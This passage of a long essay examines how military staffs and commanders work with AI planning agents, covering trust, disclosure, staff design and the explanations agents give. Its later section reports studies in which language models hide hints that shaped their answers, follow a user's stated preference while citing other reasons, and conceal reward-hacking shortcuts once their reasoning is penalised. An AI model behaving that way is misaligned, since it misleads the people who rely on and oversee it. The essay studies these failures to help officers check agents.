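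Commanders were tempted to intervene constantly long before AI. Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian general staff from 1857, thought the advantage of doing so was "largely illusory". The commander takes over other people's work, makes them less effective, and ends up with more tasks than one person can do. The loss of trust makes this worse. If a colonel has rerouted a company commander's convoy twice, the company commander will wait for instructions the third time, even if the colonel's map doesn't show a collapsed culvert.

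Tighter control is sometimes right, though. *ADP 6-0* lists river crossings among the operations that may need it, because many units must move in a fixed order. Subordinates are unlikely to take offence at a colonel who follows this doctrine, explains why, and loosens control after the crossing.

Hofstetter and colleagues also argue that AI can strengthen delegation by giving small units their own analysis, so they need not wait for headquarters. They quote a prediction from the 1990s that mission command would die with the last non-digital company command. Armies have since digitised and still teach mission command, so technology alone evidently does not determine whether it survives. But Hofstetter and colleagues' argument is conceptual, and they do not measure whether commanders with AI delegate more or less.

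### How AI could raise trust

AI can also give a colonel better grounds for trusting people. An agent can record which data it used and what the officer changed. Few handwritten estimates included this information. A colonel could see from a handful of these records that the logistics officer always corrects the road speeds. This would help most with officers who have just arrived. *ADP 6-0* notes that in large-scale combat, where units move quickly between commanders, commanders must assume a basic level of competence in teams they do not know.

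The records could do harm if officers felt watched. A captain who expects the colonel to read every question put to the agent may stop asking the basic ones. Staffs would avoid most of this problem by attaching the sources and corrections to the finished estimate and keeping the rest of the conversation private.

AI can raise objections that juniors would not. In the civilian study *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, one participant felt that the AI devil's advocate gave "a little more power to minority opinions". Junior participants felt only slightly safer, and the increase was not statistically significant.

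The brigade at Fort Polk used a simpler method. Its executive officer had an AI tool generate hard questions about the plan and took them into a staff meeting, according to a Modern War Institute article by the brigade's captains. One question was what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early. Anyone can answer such a question without accusing a colleague of a mistake. The captains say the practice made the staff's work more rigorous.

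### A sound estimate that a machine mostly wrote

A lieutenant hands in a fuel estimate that proves correct, then mentions that an AI agent wrote about 90% of it. The colonel has good reason to use the estimate but does not yet know whether to trust the lieutenant with the next one.

Armies have never required officers to write everything that goes out in their name. *ADP 6-0* quotes the British field marshal William Slim, who said he never wrote his own operation orders during the Second World War, except for the intention, which he drafted himself because it stated what he wanted to achieve. By that standard, it matters little how much of the text the lieutenant typed.

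The lieutenant's contribution is what matters. One lieutenant might have phoned the engineer about the road, learned that a culvert had collapsed, and had the agent start again. Another might have forwarded the first draft, which happened to be right because the road was clear that day. If the colonel asks what would change if the northern road closed, the first lieutenant can probably answer at once, while the second may have to go back to the agent.

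The first lieutenant deserves more trust than before, despite disclosing the use of AI. The second has shown only that the agent worked once. If the colonel penalizes both for using AI, the first will learn not to disclose it.

### Declaring AI use in staff products

Organisations can let individuals decide whether to disclose AI use, require them to disclose it, or try to make AI use so ordinary that admitting it does little damage to trust. Schilke and Reimann warn that an unenforced requirement penalises those who obey it. They suggest that organisations that require disclosure also tell staff that AI use is a normal part of the job. They think people can limit the loss of trust by showing that they put in effort and take responsibility for the result.

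A bare label such as "AI was used" would soon appear on nearly every staff product and tell the colonel very little. Wilcox and Metcalf disclose more in their article. They name ChatGPT and Gemini among the tools they used, say these helped refine the text, and state that they reviewed the content and take full responsibility for it. But they don't say which parts they checked or what they changed.

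The captains at Fort Polk recommend naming a validator for each type of product to confirm that it is correct before it goes out. A declaration on the lieutenant's estimate could both disclose the agent's role and record what was checked: "An agent drafted this from the 0600 fuel data. I confirmed the route with the engineer and corrected the travel times. I have not checked the figures for the southern road." The last sentence may be the most useful, because the colonel then knows which figures still need checking. An officer will write it only if admitting a gap is safe.

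Commanders should make declarations too, because the director who lost trust in the warehouse experiment was a superior. The captains would forbid using AI to write the commander's intent. Subordinates act on that paragraph when they cannot reach the commander, so they need to know that it is what the commander wants.

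## Leading a staff that includes AI agents

Writing the intent is only one part of leading a staff, and probably the part a commander should be most reluctant to hand to an agent. Other parts may be easier to share. For example, an agent can draw up the planning timetable. Splitting leadership into functions helps show what changes when some members of a staff are software. These functions are setting the aim, dividing the work, drawing out dissent, deciding, developing people and answering for results.

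*Leadership as Coordination Control* (2026), a study of teams made up of AI agents, adopts a functional view of leadership from older research on organisations, in which a leader adds value only by supplying something the team would otherwise lack. On this view, able subordinates with clear tasks may not need a leader. A colonel who spends the 40 minutes before a river crossing checking the agent's fuel arithmetic is therefore leading badly if nobody has asked the engineer about the riverbank.

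### What changes in each function

Setting the aim matters more when agents do the planning, because they work quickly within whatever question they get. If the colonel asks whether to cross the river in the north or the south, the question excludes waiting a day for bridging equipment. Waiting becomes a possible answer if the colonel instead asks how to get the brigade across by Thursday night with enough fuel to fight on the far bank. A good operations officer would probably notice that the first question was too narrow, but the colonel can't count on an agent to notice.

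Balis and O'Neill report early signs from military experiments that commanders will have to spend more of their effort framing problems. In their civilian example, a model of the AIDS epidemic in Africa used people's total number of sexual contacts when the number of different partners mattered more, a framing error that faster computing would not have fixed.

Leaders divide work among people according to what each does well and what each needs to learn. An agent doesn't need rest or assignments that develop its skills, so a leader may want to give it everything it does well. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to work on advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. The human-AI teams produced 50% more advertisements per worker, with better text but worse images. They also delegated more, and their advertisements were more alike. Advertisements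 are very different from war plans, but the Army's planning process calls for several distinct courses of action, and planners who delegate all of them to one agent may get several versions of the same plan.

An agent can give the colonel ten objections in a minute, but the colonel still has to ask the officers for information the agent doesn't have. It is better to ask them before they see the agent's list, because the list can make it seem that there is nothing left to add.

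Balis and O'Neill recommend that commanders use both analysis and intuition to make decisions. If the two agree, the commander can act with confidence, and if they disagree, the commander should look further. Their example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose warning system reported five American missiles in 1983. Petrov waited because the report did not feel right, and it was false. This is one famous success, and many other officers' hunches have been wrong. The advice is still useful because investigating a hunch is much safer than trusting it without checking.

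Leaders cannot really develop agents as they develop people. A colonel can give a promising captain a harder job and discuss the mistakes afterwards, and the captain may command a brigade one day. Engineers, often working elsewhere, improve the agents. Of a leader's duties, answering for results changes least in principle, but a colonel who replaces officers with agents answers for more of the work alone.

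### Leading people and leading agents: an experiment

*Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) tested whether people who lead humans well also lead AI agents well. In the study, 249 civilians led small groups solving hidden-profile puzzles. Each civilian led six groups of three humans and six groups of three AI agents running GPT-4o. The human and AI sessions were a day or two apart, and about half the leaders started with the agents.

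In one puzzle, the group had to identify a rare fish and the virus making it ill. Each question had five possible answers, and half of each member's clues were private. Followers could talk only to the leader, who gathered the clues, watched the time and submitted the answer as percentages, because the clues sometimes left several options equally likely. This setup resembles a colonel and staff more closely than one in which group members vote.

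The researchers repeatedly assigned leaders to groups at random and compared each group's score with a prediction based on its members' individual skills. This separated a leader's effect from the luck of getting able followers. Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, while those one standard deviation below solved 10%. The weaker leaders' answers were close to guesses, so they had apparently learned little from their followers.

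Leaders' scores with agents and with people had a correlation of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.88), where 1 would be a perfect match. This figure is corrected for noise in the scores, and the uncorrected one is 0.67. Some of the match comes from hard skills such as fast typing and logical reasoning. After accounting for those, Weidmann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 (0.57 to 0.81), or 0.52 uncorrected. Squaring 0.69 gives 0.48, so the two kinds of leadership skill share about half their variation.

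Good leaders of both people and agents asked more questions, had more back-and-forth with their followers and said "we" and "us" more often, but did not use more words overall. Five measures of communication together explained only 14% of the variation between leaders when they led people and 8% when they led agents. Leaders who already understand a puzzle may ask more questions because they can see what is missing, so copying the habit may not bring the same success.

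Positive language predicted success about twice as strongly in human groups as in AI groups. Some leaders preferred working with strong human followers over the agents, because the humans filtered information and occasionally suggested a better way to solve the puzzle.

The experiment does not show that leading agents is the same as leading soldiers. Weidmann and colleagues wanted a cheap test of how people lead other people, and the AI version cost $23 per participant, compared with $114 for the human one. Nobody was frightened or exhausted, and no follower had to risk death on the leader's orders. The clues were reliable, unlike an unconfirmed drone report, and followers had no favourite plan to defend. No group mixed people and agents. The correlation shows that the same individuals tend to do well at both tasks, but not that practice with agents makes anyone a better leader of people.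 The researchers have not yet compared their scores with leaders' success outside the laboratory.

### When the AI assigns the work

*Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (2025) distinguishes three roles for an agent. A follower takes instructions, a peer has the same authority over decisions as the humans, and a leader starts or guides what the team does. Armies mostly discuss agents as followers, but an agent that sets the staff's timetable and tells each section what to deliver is a leader in this sense, even though the colonel outranks everyone on the staff.

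In an early test, reported in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) asked 24 people to fetch and assemble Lego parts with a robot and a human assistant. Each participant worked under three arrangements, which differed in who assigned the tasks to team members. The robot always decided the order of the tasks.

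| Who assigned the tasks | Average time to plan | Average time to build |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 315 seconds | 582 seconds |
| The participant chose their own tasks, and the robot assigned the rest | 108 seconds | 564 seconds |
| The robot | 30 seconds | 520 seconds |

The researchers expected people to prefer the arrangement between full human control and full robot control. Most preferred to let the robot assign everything, though one objected that "There is something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers." Of the 347 seconds the robot saved compared with full human control, 285 came from faster planning. The robot ran a scheduling algorithm for building a Lego model, with known task times and speed as the only aim, and nobody had to decide whether the task was worth doing.

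*AI and jobs* (2025), a review, describes a 2024 online experiment in which people with AI managers and people with human ones did not differ significantly in performance, motivation, sense of fairness or future commitment. In the study's survey, however, people strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. The review also reports that people feel they have lower status when an algorithm manages them, because this suggests their work is simple, and that they find the same supportive message less empathetic when it is labelled as coming from AI. An officer might therefore accept a timetable from an agent but take little comfort from its praise.

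BBC's *Would having an AI boss be better than your current human one?* describes a small trial of an AI manager at a marketing agency, which the product's maker ran with academics. Employees planned their day in advance 44% of the time with the AI manager, 45% with a human manager and 72% with both. The rates for logging in on time barely differed, at 42%, 44% and 46%. Reminders are a narrow part of management, but the combined result for planning suggests that an agent could take over reminding staff while a chief of staff talks to people.

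Even a trivial feature of an AI manager, such as its gender, can affect how people react to its decisions. In Cui and Yasseri (2026), a manager awarded a bonus to one member of a three-person team. People who were denied the bonus reacted more negatively when the manager was a female AI, although the decision was identical.

In *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026), Li, Liu and colleagues tested whether AI models hand work to a person at the right times. A model and a person each controlled a figure in a maze and shared the goal of getting either figure to the target. On each turn, the model could move its own figure, hand the move to the person with a direction, or hand it over and let the person choose the direction.

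Three of the four models solved nearly every maze alone. They almost always took the first move themselves when their route was as short as the person's or shorter. When the person's route was two steps shorter, they gave the person the first move about 80% of the time. The weakest model, which solved only 22% of mazes alone, showed no such pattern. None of the models let the person choose the direction of the first move.

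Li and colleagues played the human side themselves, so the results are weak evidence of how other people would respond to such a leader. It also made sense for the models to give directions, because they could see the whole maze and the person could see only the part nearby. At the river, by contrast, an agent that assigned the engineer a route with every task would be directing the person who knew the ground best.

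### How many agents one officer can direct

Span of control is the number of subordinates one leader can effectively direct. AI agents may not remove this limit, because somebody still has to use what they produce, even though a commander can start a hundred of them as easily as one.

*Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (2026) describes a system in which one AI model managed others by assigning them software repairs. In an early run, the manager issued 317 exploratory tasks for a single problem and crashed the system. Even in ordinary runs, tasks beyond the first three or four in a round rarely changed the plan. The manager also did worse when it could open the files itself than when it had to rely on written reports from its workers. This resembles Moltke's complaint about commanders who do other people's jobs, though a colonel may not have the same limits as an AI manager.

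The time needed to check agents' work largely limits how many a person can supervise. Suppose an agent delivers a product every 30 minutes and an officer needs 10 minutes to check it. The officer can supervise three agents and do nothing else. If a new model delivers every 10 minutes, the same officer can supervise only one. Faster agents therefore reduce the span of control unless checking gets faster too, or the officer decides some products don't need checking.

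Gombolay and colleagues cite older studies in which people's workload rose greatly and their performance fell once they operated more than two robots. Today's agents need much less steering, so a headquarters should not base its staffing on that number. It could find its own limit by adding agents during an exercise until its officers start missing errors planted to test them.

### Proposed designs for a new staff

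The best-known redesign comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. *Rethink Napoleonic Staff* (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025) describes three ways to replace today's numbered branches with fewer people and many agents.

| Design | How it works | Main weakness | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networked | Each section keeps a small team and gets its own agent. The agents pass results to one another, and people review them. | Links between the agents can break. | 3.59 |
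| Relational | Rival clusters of agents each produce whole plans. A commander or a few senior officers choose among them. | Everything depends on those few people. | 3.90 |
| Adaptive | A small staff works through a planning agent. Other agents keep testing the plan against events and sending back changes. | Constant revision can overload people or pull the effort apart. | 4.39 |

At the river, an intelligence agent in a Networked staff would send the drone report to an operations agent, provided somebody had entered it. In a Relational staff, competing clusters would give the colonel two complete plans, one for the north and one for the south. An Adaptive staff would start with one plan and revise it when the patrol reported the soft bank.

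Jensen and Strohmeyer got these scores by having ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini assess each design against three campaigns from Chinese doctrine: a blockade, a missile and air bombardment, and a landing. They also held three workshops with experienced officers to develop and challenge the designs. They report that the differences between the average scores are statistically significant, which means only that the models' ratings differed by more than chance would explain. This doesn't show which staff would fight better, because no one formed the three staffs and had them plan against an opponent. The models also learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent judges. They rated descriptions of the designs, and one description presented its design as the one that adapts.

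Some of the claims about the result are too strong. In Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures*, Jensen writes that the Adaptive design outperformed the alternatives in each case. But the CSIS study reports that Claude strongly favoured the Relational design against a landing. Jensen and Strohmeyer also think human judgement in the Relational design would be an important safeguard early in a blockade, when a misread signal could start a war.

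The study's funding and industry ties are a further reason for caution. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, the CSIS summary by Jensen and Strohmeyer, says that the Pentagon's AI office funded the work and lists Strohmeyer as a director at Scale AI, which builds Thunderforge. The staff designs still need testing, however, and the study's main recommendation is a sound way to do it. It asks the Pentagon for several years of wargames in which competing designs face the same scenarios.

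Balis and O'Neill make a more modest proposal. They expect headquarters to become smaller and flatter, with information moving directly between sections instead of up through layers of approval. They base this on the experience of businesses, and they doubt that one design will suit every mission. Britain's Standing Joint Force Headquarters once organised itself around four functions (understand, design, operate and enable) and then went back to the numbered branches. These proved a poor fit during a 2021 exercise with AI decision tools, and the headquarters had to reorganise to work with other agencies.

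Nichols's plan for units of agents under a human commander would go furthest, since it puts agents in the subordinate posts. Like the Relational design, it relies on one person's judgement, and the commander would also have fewer people nearby who could say that judgement was wrong.

Wilcox and Metcalf reject major reorganisation for now because they think agents cannot yet do the work reliably. Their evidence for this comes from GPT-4o, which is outdated. But they also worry about separating decisions over violence from the people responsible for those decisions. That worry does not depend on the model, and a better agent could add to it by making the separation more attractive.

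### The case for spare people

An enemy will try to cut the network that agents run on. Suppose a plan takes 200 hours of staff work by hand, any number of people can share the work perfectly, and agents reduce the whole job to two hours.

| Headquarters | Time to plan with agents working | Time to plan with agents down |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people, no agents | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 20 people with agents | 2 hours | 10 hours |
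| 5 people with agents | 2 hours | 40 hours |

Average planning time is a poor way to compare the five-person headquarters with the 20-person one, because an enemy will choose to jam the network just before an attack, when a plan that takes 40 hours is useless. The smaller staff looks as good as the larger one whenever the network works, and its average planning time is shorter if the agents are down less than 21% of the time.

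Balis and O'Neill expect headquarters to stay larger than the technology would require. They note that today's staffs carry extra people to make up for human frailty, and think armies will also need them to make up for the frailty of AI. People also need sleep, and faster planning may keep headquarters working 24 hours a day.

Large headquarters are also dangerous. In the Defense One article, Jensen points to Ukraine, where sprawling Russian command posts became easy targets for artillery, missiles and drones. One strike could kill all 20 people in a tent. Armies could meet both concerns by spreading the 20 over several sites, each able to plan by hand, though that would require more radios and practice.

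A commander who works with an AI agent also needs a trained replacement. An essay on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, describes a hypothetical agent that has trained with one battlegroup commander for years and is still running after that commander is killed in battle. A successor who switches the agent off loses what it has learned, but deferring to it would leave the agent in effective command. Armies could reduce these risks by having the second-in-command train with the same agent and regularly plan without it.

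### Where experienced commanders will come from

The Cove's imagined battlegroup commander has about 20 years' experience, much of it in smaller commands. If an army gave its lieutenants' and captains' planning work to agents now, the full effect on its commanders might not appear until the 2040s, too late for those officers to make up the experience they had missed.

The essay argues that a commander's intuition comes from studying theory, repeated practice and lessons from success and failure, and that each use of the agent risks taking away some of these. It calls this loss "cognitive debt". It also predicts that agents will crowd out young staff officers. A commander who has known an intelligence captain for a few weeks and an agent for years will probably side with the agent, and the captain will get fewer chances to be right. The essay presents no data, so these are only plausible predictions.

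The size of the loss depends on what the agent takes over. Spending the night aligning boxes on slides probably teaches a captain nothing that a future commander needs, whereas telephoning the engineer about the road teaches a little about how plans go wrong. Much junior staff work is like the slides, so armies could in principle automate a great deal of it and end up with better-trained officers, if they spent the time saved on planning rather than on more slides.

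Cutting posts also makes it harder to find good commanders. Suppose an army needs ten new commanders a year and chooses them from 200 officers who have held planning jobs. If ability follows a bell curve and the army always identifies the best, those ten will average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean. If agents reduce the planning jobs to 50, and the army fills them without knowing who is most able, the best ten will average only 1.40. The average ability of new commanders would then fall by about two thirds of a standard deviation, even if training stayed as good.

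It could recover some of that by choosing the 50 more carefully. A cheap test like that of Weidmann and colleagues might help, once somebody has shown that it predicts success in real command. They found that people who were more willing to lead tended to be overconfident, which is one reason not to rely on volunteers. Balis and O'Neill recommend the more direct course of keeping some posts in smaller headquarters so that officers can gain experience in them. A finance department may see such posts as waste, so the army would have to count training as part of what a headquarters produces.

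Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, predicts that AI will control the decisive early battles of future wars and that armies which keep people involved in the decisions will lose. Lacey still concludes that officers will need to understand war as deeply as possible. If people mainly state an intent and machines carry it out at great speed, a badly judged intent will do damage before anyone can correct it. Officers in that role would have even less chance to learn from practice than today's officers do.

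### Keeping the skill

Wilcox and Metcalf advise officers to think a problem through before consulting the machine, both to protect the decision at hand and to preserve their skill over the years. They argue that the practice preserves skill but offer no measurements.

An army staff college could test whether officers keep more of their planning skill when they write a short estimate before consulting an AI agent. In every planning exercise for six months, half a class would consult an agent from the start, and the other half would write the estimate first. Both halves would then plan an unfamiliar operation without an agent, and markers who didn't know which officers were in which half would score the plans. A third group that never used agents would show whether writing first preserves the skill fully or only slows its loss.

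Officers also need to learn where agents fail. Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to deliberately break models in training before using them in operations, which seems better than a lecture on the models' limits. Jensen wants officers to learn to build agents as well. Balis and O'Neill want officers to be taught data and technology earlier in their careers. They heard that British majors chosen for staff college often score in the bottom quarter for numeracy. Officers will have trouble judging an agent's report of 85% confidence in a crossing plan if they struggle with percentages or have never planned a crossing.

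One exercise can serve several of these purposes. Partway through planning, the organisers switch off the agents without warning, and the staff has to finish the plan by hand. The captains get practice, the colonel sees which of them can plan, and the headquarters finds out whether it has kept enough people to plan without agents.

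## What explanations must give a commander

Officers who can still plan by hand can compare an agent's plan with what they would have done. To challenge the plan, they also need to know what it is based on, but at the river the colonel's screen showed only a recommended site and the figure 85%. Balis and O'Neill want commanders to understand their artificial teammates well enough to work with them and to challenge them. An agent can explain its recommendation, but even a well-written, persuasive explanation may not give commanders that understanding.

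### Transparency, interpretability, explanation and justification

Researchers often use these words interchangeably, but they name different things:

- *Transparency* means that people can get information about a system, such as what data it uses, what it is doing now and how it did in tests.
- *Interpretability* means that a person can follow the steps by which the system itself turns inputs into a result.
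- An *explanation* is an account of why the system produced a result. A local explanation covers one recommendation, and a global one covers how the system behaves in general.
- A *justification* gives reasons for thinking the result is a good one, whether or not those reasons helped to produce it.

A program that calculates a convoy's arrival time from distance and speed is interpretable, because the logistics officer can redo the calculation. A large language model is not interpretable, because nobody can follow how its billions of internal numbers lead to a particular plan. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) calls such systems opaque. Their makers can still be fairly transparent by publishing test results.

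Armies can't avoid the problem by buying only interpretable software. Balis and O'Neill note that rule-based AI is precise and explainable but suits well-defined problems, whereas neural networks cope better with the incomplete data a brigade usually has.

A justification, which gives good reasons for a choice, is easy to confuse with an explanation, which gives the reasons that led to it. Suppose the agent picks the northern site because that site came first in its list of options, but writes to the colonel that the north has better cover. If the north does have better cover, the justification is sound, but the explanation is still false. An officer who believes it will be surprised when somebody lists the southern site first and the agent picks that one instead.

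### What the leader has to do

A person in a leading role sets the aim, can judge and refuse advice, and answers for the result. When the advice comes from an agent, this involves four tasks, and each needs different information:

1. *Judge whether to accept the advice.* The agent's account must make claims that somebody in the headquarters can check.
2. *Foresee where the system will fail.* The leader needs to know what the agent assumed, what data it lacked and in which conditions it has done badly before.
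3. *Redirect it.* The leader needs to see the aim and limits the agent worked to and the options it dropped.
4. *Answer for the decision afterwards.* Somebody must have kept a record of what the agent had and what led to its recommendation.

The colonel does not have to do all of this alone. The engineer can best judge a claim about a riverbank, and an investigator may be the main reader of the record.

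Researchers who study situation awareness have arrived at similar lists. The engineer Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and anticipating what will happen next. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory applied these three levels to agents in 2014. In their model, an agent should show its goals and current actions, then its reasoning and the constraints on it, and finally what it expects to happen and how uncertain that is. Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah used the same levels for explanations in 2020. In their framework, explanations should cover what a system did, why it did it, and what it would do next or in other circumstances.

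Commanders mainly use the first two levels to judge advice and the third to foresee failure. Knowing what the agent would do in Sanneman and Shah's "other circumstances" also helps them redirect it. For example, a colonel who knows that the agent would recommend waiting if the deadline moved knows which instruction to change. Situation awareness is less relevant when commanders must answer for a decision months later, because they then depend on records. The levels describe the kinds of information an agent should supply, but an account can include every kind and still be false.

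### Two explanations of the northern crossing

Suppose the colonel asks the planning agent why it recommends the north. It might produce this smooth explanation:

> Analysis of terrain, enemy activity and logistics indicates that the northern site best balances speed, protection and flexibility. It supports the commander's intent and keeps risk acceptable. Confidence is high (85%).

Or it might produce this itemised one:

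> - *Recommendation:* the northern site, which has an 85% chance of being the better of the two, given the data below
> - *Sources:* the route map, confirmed intelligence reports up to 0500, and fuel stocks at 0600
> - *Missing data:* a survey of either exit bank since the rain, road checks since Monday, and all unconfirmed intelligence reports
> - *Assumptions:* Tanks can climb the northern bank easily, the supply road is open, and the enemy cannot watch the site.
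> - *Discarded option:* waiting a day for bridging equipment, because the task was to choose a site for today
> - *What would change this:* The north leads by two points, and each assumption is worth one. The sites tie if two assumptions are wrong, and the south leads if all three are.

The smooth explanation gives no grounds for choosing one site over the other, because an officer could replace "northern" with "southern" without changing another word. Yet it mentions an aim, some reasons and a degree of confidence, so a careless evaluator could mark all three of Jessie Chen's levels as met.

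| What the colonel must do | Smooth explanation | Itemised explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether to accept the advice | No help. Nobody can check any of it. | Mostly. Officers can check the bank, the road and the high ground. |
| Foresee where the agent will fail | No help | Partly. It lists gaps and assumptions but not the agent's past record. |
| Redirect the agent | No help | Yes. The colonel can add data or put waiting back on the list. |
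| Answer for the decision | Shows only that the agent favoured the north | Partly. It records what the agent had, provided the account is true. |

The list of missing data may be the most useful part, because three officers can see from it that what they know matters, and they can speak up without contradicting anybody. The engineer sees that the agent has no survey of the bank and mentions the patrol. The logistics officer sees the gap in the road checks and brings up the culvert. The intelligence officer learns that the agent did not have the drone report.

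But an agent can list data as missing only if it has some reason to expect that data. If nothing in its instructions or training connects river crossings with culverts, it won't report missing culvert data. Staffs could reduce this risk by writing a standing list of what any crossing plan needs and having the agent mark which items are missing.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

By 2020 several studies had found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in these studies the AI alone would have done better than the people it advised. In one study, people working alone spotted fake reviews 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and the two together 75%.

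Explanations can raise people's accuracy without helping them judge whether the AI's advice is right. Suppose people choose between two options, and an explanation makes them accept the advice 10 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. If the AI is right 87% of the time, people gain 8.7 correct answers in every hundred and lose 1.3, so their accuracy rises by 7.4 points. If the AI is right half the time, the gains and losses cancel out.

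Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants either judged whether beer and book reviews were favourable or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a written argument. People working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing only the AI's answer and confidence. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong.

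In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that the reason is that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the answer. Their example is a maze in which the AI says whether there is a way through. Without an explanation, a person must solve the maze or take the answer on trust. If the AI draws its path, the person can trace it in seconds and confirm the answer if the path crosses no walls. If it does cross one, there may still be another way through.

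Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier comparisons by this standard. In 24 of them, the explanation did not allow verification, and explaining never clearly made the human-AI pair outperform the better of its two members. In the other five, the explanation did allow verification, and the pair outperformed both members. This is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public.

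Nobody can verify in advance that the north is the better crossing, but the itemised explanation breaks that recommendation into smaller claims that people can check. For example, an engineer can go to the bank and see whether tanks can climb it. Such checks take time, and the colonel has only 40 minutes.

These experiments all used civilians and older AI systems, but two more recent findings are consistent with them. In *Beyond Accuracy*, people did better when the AI's confidence was informative, and in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, they did better when they could converse with the AI. A staff should therefore ask for both features before it asks for better-written explanations.

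### Why a model's stated reasons may be false

Language models can write a convincing reason for almost anything, but that reason may have had nothing to do with how they reached their answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects what produced the output, from its plausibility, or how convincing people find it.

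Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This text affects the answer, but it is not guaranteed to include every influence on it. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, reports that changing the order of multiple-choice options can change a model's answer, and that the model then writes a logical-sounding argument that never mentions the order. Models also sometimes correct an error internally but leave it in their written reasoning.

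Researchers usually test faithfulness by asking a model a question, then asking it again with a hint that points to one answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. Anthropic ran such tests in 2025 with six kinds of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), when a hint had changed the model's answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so officers should not take length as a sign of candour.

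Those models are now old. Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training method predicted the rate better than model size did. An army therefore can't assume that one model's record applies to another.

An officer may also see less than these researchers did. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) distinguishes a model's working from the answer it shows the user. Using a simple keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the workings but only 28.6% of the answers. Young suspects that models suppress the information, but the gap could also arise because a short answer leaves out most of the working. In either case, an officer who reads only the answer will often miss the hint.

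Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested whether instructions get models to report hints, using 11 models and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning did not significantly change that rate (21.8%). Ordering them to report any hints raised it to 100%, but they also appeared to report a hint in 68.2% of trials that had none. Under that order, accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points and models followed the wrong hints more often.

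Some of these figures may exaggerate the problem, because Mehta counted every trial, including those in which the model ignored the hint and had little reason to mention it. The scoring program searched for words such as "hint", so it may have counted "I see no hints" as a report of one. The general warning still applies, because models often followed wrong hints, especially hints about what a user believed, which led them to the wrong answer 45.5% of the time. If the colonel types "I'm leaning north, what do you think?", the agent may agree because of that preference but mention only terrain in its explanation. It is safer for the colonel to ask before revealing a preference.

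Training can make a model's written reasoning less faithful. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to earn a good grade without doing the task properly. By the end, the model used words associated with shortcuts 61% less often, but its solutions showed 26% more signs of shortcuts. The share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

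If those signs indicate real shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the omissions. An army could make the same mistake by training its agents to write explanations that officers rate highly, because the agents might learn to write better-rated explanations without planning any differently.

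The tests behind these percentages plant a misleading cue and count the explanations that omit it. An ordinary planning question may contain no such cue, so the percentages don't measure the share of false explanations in a headquarters. Young also cites researchers who argue that written reasoning can usefully warn of trouble even if it is incomplete.

### When faithfulness matters

Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to how well people decide. They have a good case when it comes to judging a single recommendation. If the agent writes that the northern bank is firm, the engineer can check the bank, and it doesn't matter whether that claim influenced the agent.

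Whether an explanation is faithful matters a great deal for the leader's other tasks. Suppose the agent chose the north because the colonel seemed to prefer it, but cited the firm bank. The engineer corrects the data on the bank, and the agent still recommends the north, now citing better cover. Without knowing the real reason, the colonel can't redirect the agent or predict what it will do next time. An inquiry that relied on the stated reason would wrongly blame the survey. Fok and Weld concede that faithful explanations may help people debug a system or predict how well it will generalise.

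A staff can test an agent's stated reason by changing the inputs and running the comparison again. If the agent says that cover was decisive, the staff can remove the data on cover and see whether the agent's preference for the north weakens. They can also list the south first to see whether the order affects the answer. An agent may give different answers to the same question, so the staff should run each version several times.

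Changing one fact at a time can mislead, however. With the invented scores, the agent still recommends the north when the staff enters any one of the three officers' facts alone, so each fact looks irrelevant, although all three together put the south ahead. Officers should therefore check how much each fact shrinks the lead as well as which site wins.

### Wood's case against relying on explanations

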